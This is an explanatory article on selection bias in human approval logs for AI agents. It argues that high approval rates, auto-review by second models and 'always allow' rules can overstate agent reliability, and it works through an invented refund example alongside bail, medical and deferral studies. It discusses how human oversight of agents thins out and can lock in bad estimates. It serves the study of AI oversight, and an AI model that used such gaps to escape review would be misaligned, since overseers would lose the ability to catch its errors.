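# Selection bias when human approval records are used to grant AI agents more autonomy

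## How do approval records become a case for more autonomy?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it do things like run commands, edit files, send emails or refund customers. Organisations usually start by having a person approve or reject the actions the agent proposes, and the software records these decisions. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found this kind of approval in 15. After a few weeks, the record contains hundreds of approvals and hardly any rejections, and someone suggests that the agent no longer needs approval.

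Selection bias is the error of drawing a conclusion about one set of cases from records of a systematically different set. Approval records are prone to this error because people judge only the actions that the software sends them, and the software does not pick those actions at random.

### One action through the gate

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a parcel never came, and the agent proposes a 45-dollar refund. The proposal first goes through the gate, the rule or model that decides whether a proposed action runs immediately, is blocked, or waits for a person. This shop's gate computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from the refund amount, the age of the account and the number of earlier refunds. If the score is below 0.3, the refund runs immediately. If it is above 0.9, the gate blocks the refund. Anything in between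 goes to a staff member, who approves or rejects it.

The log grows as the proposal moves along. It first receives the proposal itself, then the score, the thresholds in force and the route. If the proposal went to staff, the log also receives their verdict, the reviewer's decision to approve or reject. If the payment went out, there is a line for that too, and over the following weeks the shop may learn the outcome, meaning what the action in fact led to. Perhaps the parcel turns up at a neighbour's house. A verdict exists only if someone reviewed the action, and an outcome only if the agent carried it out:

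| What happened to the proposal | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It ran at once | none | exists |
| It waited, and staff approved it | approve | exists |
| It waited, and staff rejected it | reject | none |
| The gate blocked it | none | none |

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes one log event for the decision on whether a tool may run and another for the result. A rejected call never produces a result event. The result event has a field for success, but a command that ran without errors and deleted the wrong folder would count as a success, so the field doesn't show whether the action did what the user wanted.

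Counting verdicts in such a log also takes care, because not every verdict is a separate human decision. Each decision event lists a source, which is "config" for anything Claude Code settled without a prompt, whether through a user's rule, a company policy or the session's mode. When a user at the terminal picks "Yes, and don't ask again", the log attributes that click to the user and all later matching calls to "config". In sessions started by a script, the later matches are also attributed to the user, so one click can be counted as hundreds of approvals. If a user closes the prompt without answering, the log records a rejection. The logs of Cowork, another Anthropic agent, have a field named "classifier verdict" with the values allow, block, no verdict and unavailable, none of which records a person's decision.

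The auto-approved region is the set of actions that the gate lets run without human review, and it can include nearly everything the agent does. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes how this works for Codex, its coding agent. Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits its access to files and the network, and it needs approval only for actions that exceed those limits. The request goes to the user in manual mode. In Auto-review mode it goes to a second agent, which either approves it or refuses with a reason. After a refusal, Codex must find a safer way or stop and ask the user.

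*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 were reviewed by the second agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to proceed after four of the denials, and after the other three it stopped and asked a person. In manual mode, the same work would have produced 720 human decisions. With the second agent reviewing, people were consulted only in those three cases, and 9,993 actions ran without a human decision.

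### How the region grows

An expansion changes the gate to move a class of actions from human review into the auto-approved region. A withdrawal does the reverse. People make many expansions with one click or one line in a settings file, without thinking of them as decisions about evidence.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule by hand for Bash, the shell through which the agent runs commands. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Beyond these rules, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

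The rules tend to allow far more than the user has seen the agent do. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python command can do almost anything the computer can. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had the same kind of rule. Someone who has watched the agent run a test script thirty times, and then allows every command that begins with "python", has thirty observations of one harmless use but has allowed all the other uses too. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" clicks only widen the permissions, and that the products they surveyed have no principled way to narrow them again.

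Habit shows up in usage data too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

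Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise, in which new users approve each step and experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the figures are also consistent with more mundane explanations, some of which Anthropic lists. The product started everyone on manual approval at the time, so part of the rise may be due to people eventually changing that setting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which needs more input. And people who dislike the product leave, so those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

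An interruption is weak evidence about errors. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough to carry on alone. Anthropic still infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because interventions among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. It also bases this inference on the growing length of the longest turns.

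Vendors can change when approval is required for all users at once. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, in which a second model checks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, version 2.1.283 made this the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in general. Users who had pinned a different default kept it. The rest largely stopped making approval decisions, whatever their own record with the agent. Anthropic's argument for the change also drew on a high approval rate, but as evidence of weak review rather than of a reliable agent. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic took as a sign that many of them were no longer reading the prompts.

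### A promotion rule in full

Some designers want autonomy to widen by an explicit rule instead. Weber and Taneja (2026) describe one in *The Digital Apprentice*. For each skill, the agent is in one of four states. In Pre-L0, it watches people work and produces nothing. In L0, it drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews every draft. In L1, it produces outputs for real use, and a person endorses them before they have any external effect. In L2, it acts alone under automatic monitoring, and the person steps in only for exceptions. Moving from Pre-L0 to L0 requires an observation period and a human's permission. The later moves depend on the correction rate.

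To compute it, the system cuts the stream of outputs for a skill into windows of N consecutive outputs that do not overlap. For each output x, c(x) is 1 if the output required a human correction and 0 if it did not. The correction rate of a window W is the average:

$$\rho(W) = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{x \in W} c(x)$$

A skill moves up from its current state after window t if it meets these conditions:

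- C1, net improvement: the rate is lower than it was k windows earlier, $\rho(W_t) < \rho(W_{t-k})$, with k = 3.
- C2, low residual correction: the rate is at or below a fixed ceiling, $\rho(W_t) \le \tau_{\text{corr}}$.
- Q1, the scorer gate: at least a proportion p of the outputs in the window reach an acceptable quality score. This applies only where a validated automatic scorer exists.
- A human has authorised the move, and the system has recorded it ($H_{\text{auth}} = 1$).

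$$\text{Graduate} \iff C1 \land C2 \land (\text{no scorer} \lor Q1) \land H_{\text{auth}} = 1$$

Suppose each window holds 100 outputs, the ceiling is 5%, there is no scorer, and four windows in a row needed 12, 9, 7 and 4 corrections. The latest rate, 4%, is below the ceiling and below the 12% of three windows earlier, so the skill can move up as soon as a manager signs. The system demotes a skill automatically when its correction rate passes a demotion threshold, or when a measure of how unfamiliar the inputs are passes a separate limit. To move back up, the skill must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

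Under a literal reading of C1, an agent that never needed a correction can never graduate, because it cannot have fewer than zero corrections, but one that began badly and improved can. An agent whose true error rate stays flat will also pass C1 nearly half the time by luck, which matters more the more often someone runs the check.

Apart from the optional scorer, the promotion rule's only evidence is what the reviewer did. c(x) counts changes to the output as well as refusals, but no term in the formula represents an outcome. If a reviewer approves a bad output and a client complains a month later, the correction rate does not change. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate can mean a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend planting test cases from time to time. Their pilot tested the quality scoring and the response to unfamiliar requests,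 with a language model as judge and 40 to 60 prompts per arm. It did not test the promotion rule, so how often the rule would promote a skill too early remains unknown.

Other published rules use different criteria. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, sets a minimum of three, five and then eight work cycles before successive promotions, with an error rate below a threshold and no critical error. Any team member can trigger a demotion. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), written for network operations, combines the rate at which humans override the agent with its success rate and the share of its actions that were unnecessary or incorrect. To measure the last two, someone has to find out what the actions led to. *Soei* (2026) relies less on approvals and ties each level for coding agents to results on a fixed set of test cases and to checks on what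 the agent claims to have done.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the most careful treatment of the approval rate, which it defines as approved proposals divided by reviewed proposals, within one class of actions and one level of autonomy. It pairs this rate with two other measures, the share of reviewed proposals that a human changed and whether the outcomes were correct. If a reviewer fixes the same mistake in every proposal before approving the proposal, the approval rate is 100%, but an agent working alone would repeat the mistake every time.

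### What an expansion has to show

In an ordinary month the shop's agent proposes 10,000 refunds, none with a score high enough for the gate to block. The 6,000 that score below 0.3 run unreviewed. Staff review the other 4,000, of which 200 are wrong, meaning the shop did not owe the customer the money. The operations manager now wants to raise the lower threshold from 0.3 to 0.6. Then 3,000 of the reviewed refunds, 60 of them wrong, would run unreviewed, and staff would still review the other 1,000, 140 of them wrong. So the error rate is 5% among all reviewed refunds, 2% among those that would no longer be reviewed, and 14% among those that still would be. We know these error counts only because the case is invented. A real shop has to infer errors from its staff's verdicts, and it has no verdicts on the 6,000 refunds that already run unreviewed.

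If staff catch every wrong refund and reject no good one, the approval rate is 95% overall and 98% for the class that the manager wants to free from review. Either figure would look persuasive, but the case for expansion depends on the future error rate in that class when nobody checks the refunds before the money goes out.

The 98% describes the right refunds, but only past ones. Next month may bring a new version of the model, a new line of products, or customers who have worked out what gets through. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) accounts for such changes in its promotion condition, under which an observation that was valid when recorded does not automatically count for the state after the change. The 98% also describes refunds that a person handled. If staff quietly corrected some amounts before approving them, removing the review also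 removes those corrections.

How much this matters depends on what the errors cost. At 45 dollars a refund, 60 errors cost the shop 2,700 dollars a month. Skipping review saves the staff 100 hours, at two minutes a review, and many shops would accept that trade. But if the true error rate without review turned out to be 14%, like that of the refunds still under review, errors in the same 3,000 refunds would cost the shop 18,900 dollars a month.

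## Which actions do the records leave out, and which way does that bias the numbers?

The shop logs 10,000 refunds each month, but staff approve or reject only 4,000 of them. The gate sends them those 4,000 because they look riskier than the rest, so their error rate may differ from that of the other 6,000. Courts, lenders and hospitals have had the same problem for decades, and most of the theory comes from those fields.

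### Selective labels

A judge who rules on bail decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court later learns whether released defendants return for their hearings, but nobody learns whether detained defendants would have returned. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this example. A label is the recorded answer for a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. The labelled cases are then not a random sample, so a prediction rule tested on them is tested only on people whom a judge already considered safe enough to release.

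Medicine has an older version of this problem, called verification bias, for which Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. Doctors often have both a cheap test and a definitive but invasive one, and they give the invasive test mainly to patients whose cheap test suggests disease. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as the typical example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer.

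Trained researchers regularly miss verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies of medical tests from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias the investigators hadn't recognised. Another review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

### Missing verdicts and missing outcomes

In the bail case, a judge decides about every defendant, so only outcomes are missing. An agent's record is also missing verdicts, because the gate doesn't send every action to a person. Only actions that a person approved can have both a verdict and an outcome, so comparing the two can reveal wrong approvals but never wrong rejections.

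D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a one-sided gap in the records of a microlending company that he advised as a student. The company wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. Repayment data showed who was right when the officers had lent and the model predicted default, but there was no such data when the officers had refused a loan that the model would have made. Likewise, when a reviewer rejects an agent's proposal, there is no outcome to show whether the agent was right.

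Counting every rejection as an error by the agent is a poor way to close this gap. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent mistake in intensive care. The study covered 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have woken up, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or another fatal complication occurred. Some earlier work assumed that such patients would not have recovered. Models trained that way largely learn when doctors withdraw or limit life support, rather than who could recover.

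Similarly, an error rate based on rejections partly measures how cautious the reviewers are. If the shop's staff had rejected 250 refunds, including 50 that the shop owed, the log would give an error rate of 6.25% instead of the true 5%, and no later payment would reveal the difference. Shen and colleagues had three to five experts per patient estimate the chance of recovery under continued treatment, and treat these estimates as informed opinion rather than outcomes. A shop can check its refusals more easily, since it can still ask the courier about a parcel after refusing the refund.

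Unreviewed refunds also have outcomes, but someone has to look for them. Complaints won't reveal most wrongly paid refunds, because customers rarely report receiving money they were not owed. If the shop uses verdicts for the reviewed refunds and the absence of complaints for the others, it measures the two groups differently. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) call the medical equivalent differential verification bias.

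De Groot and colleagues give the example of a study of whether patients who can fully straighten an injured elbow can safely skip the X-ray. Patients who failed the test got an X-ray. Those who passed were supposed to get a phone call after 7 to 10 days, and an X-ray only if their answers gave cause for concern. But 181 patients who passed got an X-ray against the protocol. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to estimate what X-rays of everyone would have found, the share of passing patients without a fracture fell below the 97% that the test needed to be useful, so the phone calls had made the test look safer than it was.

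### When can a correction fill the gap?

Whether statistics can repair a record depends on why the labels are missing. Let R be 1 if an action has a label and 0 if not, let X stand for everything the log recorded about the action beforehand, and let Y be 1 if the action was wrong. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

- Labels are missing completely at random if R has nothing to do with X or Y. A coin toss for each refund would achieve this, and the error rate among the reviewed refunds would then be a fair estimate for all of them.
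- Labels are missing at random if R depends on X but, among actions with the same X, not on Y: $P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1 \mid X)$. The name is misleading, since the selection can be very strong so long as recorded features account for it.
- Labels are missing not at random if R still depends on Y among actions that look identical in the log.

Begg and Greenes' correction works when labels are missing at random. As de Groot and colleagues describe it, the analyst takes the proportion of sick people among the verified patients with a given test result and applies it to the unverified patients with the same result. If 500 patients tested negative and doctors verified 100 of them and found 4 ill, the correction estimates that 20 of the 500 are ill. Inverse probability weighting can produce the same estimate by weighting each labelled case by 1/P(R=1 | X), so a verified patient from a group with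 a one-in-five chance of verification counts as five patients.

Both methods need some labelled cases of every kind. This condition is overlap, also called positivity, and for review it means that every kind of action in question has a review probability above zero:

$$P(R=1 \mid X=x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ of interest}$$

The refund gate meets the missing-at-random condition because it routes only on a score computed from logged features. It fails the overlap condition because the review probability is zero for scores below 0.3, so the weight there would be 1/0, which is undefined.

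In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that this failure is typical of selective labels, and that the standard corrections fail even when every relevant factor is observed. They reason that decision-makers select cases by predicting the same outcome the label would record, so the cases that seem most obvious to them never get a label. In New Hampshire, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Even complete court files can't contain release outcomes for people whom no judge releases. A model trained on released defendants will still produce estimates for the others, but only by extrapolation.

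De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing outcomes with the experts' consistent predictions wherever a model of past decisions gives a case less than a 5% chance of having a recorded outcome. They tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children in records from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where the later outcome is known only if a call worker decides to investigate. The method changed little on the real data, probably because workers had screened out few cases with near-certainty. They then altered the data so that workers screened out many more cases and were always right to do so. A model trained only on the observed outcomes now did badly on the screened-out cases, and tests on the observed cases alone did not reveal it. Because the altered data assume the experts are always right, the experiment shows that such a hidden failure can happen, but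 not how often it does.

This remedy helps less with agents. A court has hundreds of consistent human decisions about murder defendants, but nobody has decided any of the shop's 6,000 low-score refunds. Only the gate treated those refunds consistently, and counting that as expert opinion would assume what the shop wants to find out. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), a later and fuller paper on the same approach, states more generally that no method can handle a violation of positivity without some other source of information.

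Approval gates are normally designed without overlap, meaning that each kind of action is either always reviewed or never reviewed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies deny rules, then allow rules, and sends the remaining actions to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tiers in which web searches and file reads always run without approval and irreversible or costly actions always wait for it. These designs are a sensible use of people's attention, but they leave the log without any reviewed cases that could stand in for the unreviewed ones.

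Labels that are missing not at random cause a further problem, which overlap doesn't solve. Suppose 1,000 refunds look identical in the log and 20 of them are wrong. Staff can pull refunds for review after reading the customer's email, which the log doesn't keep, and they pull 60% of the wrong refunds and 10% of the right ones. They review 12 wrong refunds and 98 right ones, an error rate of 10.9%. Of the 890 they don't review, 8 are wrong, an error rate of 0.9%. Weighting the reviewed refunds by logged features can't recover the error rate of the rest, because all 1,000 have the same logged features.

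Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that this kind of selection can even reverse a pattern. They trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG) which patients needed a blocked heart artery reopened or bypassed, using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive examination. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Among examined patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients who had not been examined this way, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days, which is worse than guessing.

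Their explanation is that a patient with a harmless-looking ECG gets the invasive examination only if something else worries the doctor, such as the symptoms or a blood test. So among examined patients, a harmless-looking ECG can go with serious disease, and the models learned that association. Part of the drop could come from testing the models against a different outcome, since the untested patients had no examination results to predict. But that can't explain the whole drop, because models trained on types of heart attack that show on an ECG kept an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show, fell to 0.310.

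### What the refund record leaves open

The shop has 200 known errors in 4,000 reviewed refunds, but its approval record doesn't show how many of the 6,000 unreviewed refunds are wrong. If the risk score works well and only 0.5% of them are wrong, that adds 30 errors, and the overall error rate is 230 in 10,000, or 2.3%. If fraudsters have learned to keep their claims small and use old accounts, so that 8% of the unreviewed refunds are wrong, that adds 480 errors, and the overall rate is 6.8%.

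The same missing verdicts also distort any estimate of how well the gate sorts refunds:

| | Reviewed refunds only | If 0.5% of the unreviewed are wrong | If 8% of the unreviewed are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Share of wrong refunds that the gate sent to staff | 100% | 87% | 29% |
| Share of right refunds that the gate let through | 0% | 61% | 59% |

If we think of the gate as a medical test for wrong refunds, the second row is its sensitivity and the third its specificity. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, verifying only the positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. The refund record is an extreme case because staff know only of the errors the gate caught, so the gate appears to catch every error. De Groot and colleagues note, however, that predictive values stay unbiased when verification depends on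 the test result alone. The 5% is a predictive value of this kind. It is correct for refunds that score between 0.3 and 0.9, and goes wrong only when someone applies it to other refunds.

How far off could it be? Without any assumptions about the unreviewed refunds, either none of them or all of them could be wrong. If r is the share of actions that people reviewed and e is the error rate among those, the overall error rate lies between these limits:

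$$r e \;\le\; \text{error rate} \;\le\; r e + (1 - r)$$

With r = 0.4 and e = 0.05, the range is 2% to 62%. These worst-case bounds are 60 percentage points apart because nobody reviewed 60% of the refunds, so another year of records under the same gate would not narrow them.

Nobody believes that all 6,000 refunds are wrong, so in practice people narrow the range with an assumption. A natural one is that a lower risk score never means a higher error rate. Refunds that score between 0.3 and 0.6 are wrong 2% of the time, so those below 0.3 would be wrong at most 2% of the time, and the overall rate would be between 2% and 3.2%. That range is useful, but it depends entirely on the score being right below 0.3, where there are no verdicts to test it. The assumption fails in the fraud scenario, and the approval record would not show the failure.

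The bounds also help with interpreting published figures. For Codex inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that the second agent approved 99.1% of the actions it reviewed, and that the "effective approval rate" across all actions was 99.93%. The higher figure counts every action that stayed in the sandbox as approved, although nobody reviewed it. They present it as a measure of usability, and it is a reasonable measure of how rarely Codex gets stopped, but it doesn't show how often Codex acts acceptably. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, the second agent approved 713, so even if it never made a mistake, the share of acceptable actions could be anywhere from 7.13% to 99.93%. Most actions inside a sandbox are probably harmless because the sandbox restricts what an agent can do, but the approval rate is not evidence of this.

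### When the agent looks worse than it is, and when better

A gate that sends people only the difficult actions makes the agent look worse than it is. GitHub (2026) introduced one for agents that label, assign and close issues, the entries in which software teams track bugs and requests. The agent rates its confidence in each change as high, medium or low. By default, high-confidence changes apply immediately and the others wait for someone to accept or decline them. If the ratings track accuracy, the team reviews the changes most likely to be wrong, and could decline 15% of them even if the agent is wrong only 3% of the time overall.

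If the ratings are poor, the same gate makes the agent look better than it is. An agent that misunderstands what a label means will apply it wrongly with full confidence, and nobody will be asked to review those changes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central difficulty of such systems. It studies a language model that either answers a question or passes it to a human expert, and measures the model's confidence by how well several of its own answers agree. Strong agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and the system learns whether an answer was correct only when the expert gets the question. The algorithm therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy at each level of confidence. At levels where the expert hasn't yet completed a review, it assumes an accuracy of zero, using the worst-case bound as a decision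 rule.

The direction of the bias depends on whether the unreviewed actions are wrong more or less often than the reviewed ones. In the refund example, the record overstates the agent's overall error rate if fewer than 5% of the unreviewed actions are wrong, and understates it if more than 5% are. The shop can't tell which is the case from the approval record alone. How the gate chooses actions for review gives some reason to expect one or the other, but a gate that works against ordinary mistakes can still fail against people who are trying to get past it.

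A single average can mislead even when people review every action. Suppose a coding agent asks for approval 1,000 times in a month, 970 times to run tests and 30 times to change the structure of a database. The reviewer approves all the test runs and rejects 6 of the database changes. The overall approval rate is 99.4%, but the rate for database changes is 80%. Anyone who stops reviewing the agent because of the 99.4% rate is relying mostly on its ability to run tests. The shop's overall 95% is likewise too low for the refunds that the manager wants to exempt from review and too high for the riskier ones.

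### What the record is worth for different expansions

The manager's plan is the favourable case. Staff reviewed every refund that scored between 0.3 and 0.6, so the past record is direct evidence about the class that would lose its review, and the unknown rate below 0.3 doesn't matter for this decision. The remaining gap is the missing outcomes of the 60 rejected refunds. D'Amour, explaining a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, gives the general width of the bounds on how a system acting alone compares with human decisions:

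$$U - L = (1 + \ell)\,\Pr(\text{the person refuses and the system accepts})$$

Here U and L are the upper and lower bounds on the difference in average loss from errors, and ℓ is the loss from refusing a good case relative to that from accepting a bad one. Cases that the person accepted don't widen the gap between the bounds, because their outcomes are on record. The person refuses 2% of the refunds in the manager's class, so the gap is small. Differences between strict and lenient reviewers can sometimes narrow it further. The result assumes that an outcome depends only on the decision, not on who made it. That assumption would be false if customers behaved differently once they knew that no person was reviewing the refunds.

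When every action in a class is reviewed, the manager can also compare error rates within the class. If all 60 errors came from 300 refunds on one new product line, the error rate there would be 20%, and the manager could keep those 300 under review and let the other 2,700 go through without it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system of agents for scientific computing with an approval gate that leaves such records. By default, the user must approve every workflow submission and every write outside the user's project folders, but edits inside those folders and read-only actions never need approval. Someone deciding later whether to let the agents submit workflows without approval could use a verdict on every past submission, but the same log would contain no verdicts on edits to project files.

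When people review a class of actions only if the agent asks, the approval record is much weaker evidence about the class as a whole. Suppose a GitHub agent closes 1,000 issues a month and asks for review of the 200 closures it rates medium or low confidence, and the team declines 20 of those. Assuming the team judged correctly, the error rate is 10% for the 200 reviewed closures, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 82% for all 1,000. A team might treat 10% as a pessimistic estimate for all closures and let the agent close issues in a second, busier repository. That team would be relying on the agent's high-confidence ratings, which nobody has checked.

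The agent's confidence ratings also determine which actions are approved automatically. If a new model version rates 150 of those 200 closures as high, they will be approved automatically even though nobody changed a setting. The log may not record the agent's reasons for being unsure in a usable form, in which case the labels are missing not at random. GitHub records a rationale for each change, which helps a person judge that change but doesn't make the reviewed changes representative of the others. It also warns that approvals are a convenience and not a security control, because an agent with permission to change issues can apply a change directly instead of suggesting it.

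The approval record contains no direct evidence about a class of actions that nobody has ever reviewed. The shop's gate has blocked every refund that scored above 0.9, so those refunds have neither verdicts nor outcomes, and their error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The record also has no direct evidence about a new power, such as cancelling subscriptions. Ten thousand approved refunds might reasonably make a manager more comfortable granting that power if the two tasks need the same skills. But that similarity is an assumption about the agent, and it needs separate evidence, such as tests on constructed cases or a period in which staff review every cancellation.

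## What happens to the evidence once a class of actions is no longer reviewed?

Suppose the shop's manager raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6, so that 9,000 refunds a month run unreviewed and staff see only 1,000. Nothing else changes in the first month, and the newly unreviewed class still contains 60 wrong refunds. But staff now reject 14% of the refunds they see, up from 5%, because only the riskiest ones still reach them. A dashboard with a single approval rate would show a fall from 95% to 86%, which someone could easily mistake for a decline in the agent's performance.

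A few months later the agent really does get worse, but only at the freed refunds, where the error rate rises from 2% to 6%. The dashboard doesn't move:

| | Before the expansion | After it, nothing else changed | After the freed class gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds that staff review | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate among them | 5% | 14% | 14% |
| Wrong refunds in the freed class | 60, all caught | 60, all paid | 180, all paid |
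| Monthly cost of those errors | none | 2,700 dollars | 8,100 dollars |

If an hour of staff time costs 40 dollars, the 100 hours the shop saves each month are worth 4,000 dollars. The expansion pays for itself if fewer than about 3% of the refunds that are no longer reviewed are wrong. The manager made a good decision if the error rate is 2%, but at 6% the shop loses 4,100 dollars a month, and the approval record doesn't show the loss.

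The worst-case range for the overall error rate also widens, from 2%–62% to 1.4%–91.4%. The log still contains the old verdicts on the freed class, with their 98% approval rate, but reviewers add no new ones.

### How a lucky estimate gets locked in

The manager at least had 3,000 verdicts, and the 2% was correct when staff measured it. With fewer verdicts, a manager can stop reviewing a class based on an estimate that was wrong from the start.

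Suppose the shop sells 20 product lines, the agent gets 6% of refunds wrong in every line, and a rule exempts a line from review if at most one of its first 50 reviewed refunds was wrong. Each line has a 19% chance of passing by luck, so about four of the 20 will pass. The gate then stops sending refunds from those four lines to staff. Their recorded error rate averages 1.5%, and the gate keeps using it because no new verdicts come in to correct it. This lock-in affects only estimates that are too optimistic. A line with bad luck, say six errors in its first 50 refunds, stays under review, and later verdicts pull its recorded rate back towards 6%.

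The same thing happens in reverse when a gate withholds actions. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, discuss systems in which a model that needs little compute predicts which actions justify running a model that needs more. If the first model wrongly gives an action a low score, the system never runs that action, so no outcome corrects the score. They describe the resulting labels as missing not at random. Where the log keeps the score, however, the problem is a lack of overlap, as with the shop's gate.

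Saketos and colleagues measured the effect of lock-in on their system, which refers some of a language model's questions to a human expert. They measured it as regret, the extra penalty compared with a policy that knows from the start how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a referral 0.25, and time spent waiting in the expert's queue adds a further penalty. One version estimates the model's accuracy from the plain average of the answers that the expert has checked so far. They ran this version 100 times on each of nine combinations of a model and a set of questions, with 100,000 questions per run.

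Across runs of one small model on the same set of maths problems, the regret of the plain average ranged from 11 to 10,658. Regret in the worst run was equivalent to 10,658 additional wrong answers. The runs differed in how the early checks happened to turn out. In a bad run, a few lucky answers at some level of confidence raised the average for that level, the system stopped referring those questions, and the average never came down.

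Across all nine combinations, the runs that referred the fewest questions had the highest regret, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95. A falling number of referrals in these runs was usually a sign of lock-in rather than success, and an operator looking at a single run would have had no other runs to compare it with.

### Pessimism as a remedy

The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, KL-PBD, replaces the plain average with a lower bound. If the expert has checked N answers at some level of confidence and a share $\hat h$ of them was right, the algorithm uses the lowest accuracy q that is still reasonably compatible with those checks:

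$$\underline{h} = \min\{\,q \le \hat h : N \cdot \mathrm{kl}(\hat h, q) \le \log T + \log\log T\,\}$$

Here T is the total number of questions, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly an assumed accuracy q fits an observed share $\hat h$:

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat h, q) = \hat h \log\frac{\hat h}{q} + (1-\hat h)\log\frac{1-\hat h}{1-q}$$

With T at 100,000 and a perfect record so far, the bound is 25% after 10 checks, 76% after 50 and 97% after 500. The model answers alone only if this bound is above a threshold, which depends on the queue and on how bad a referral is compared with an error. If a referral is a quarter as bad as an error and there is no queue, the threshold is 75%. A short run of lucky answers can't raise the bound that high, so the system keeps referring questions and collecting labels that could show the early answers were lucky.

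In the refund example, a review costs about 1.33 dollars and an error costs 45 dollars, so the threshold would be about 97%. A product line with 50 correct refunds in a row has a bound of 76% and would stay under review. The manager's class has 3,000 verdicts, 98% of them approvals. Its bound is 96.3%, so even this class would stay under review. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the bound would reach 97% after about 7,200 verdicts, in the third month of full review.

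Saketos and colleagues prove two upper limits on the regret of KL-PBD over $T$ questions with $K$ confidence levels. The first applies when γ, the smallest gap between a level's true accuracy and the threshold (ignoring exact ties), stays above some fixed value. Regret then grows no faster than $K \log T / \gamma$, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 questions adds about as much to the limit as going from 100,000 to a million. Without any condition on the gap, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, so four times as many questions roughly doubles the limit. In both cases, average regret per question shrinks towards zero, which it would not do for a system that had locked in a mistake. They also show that no algorithm can do much better than these limits in general.

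The experimental results are consistent with this. Between 10,000 and 100,000 questions, the regret of the plain average grew about tenfold, while that of KL-PBD and a less cautious variant grew 1.6- to 4.4-fold. On the maths problems above, the mean regret was 1,141 for the plain average, 298 for KL-PBD and 115 for the variant. The luckiest run of the plain average had a regret of only 11, which is lower than is typical for either of the other methods, so a team that got lucky with the plain average could conclude that caution is a waste of money.

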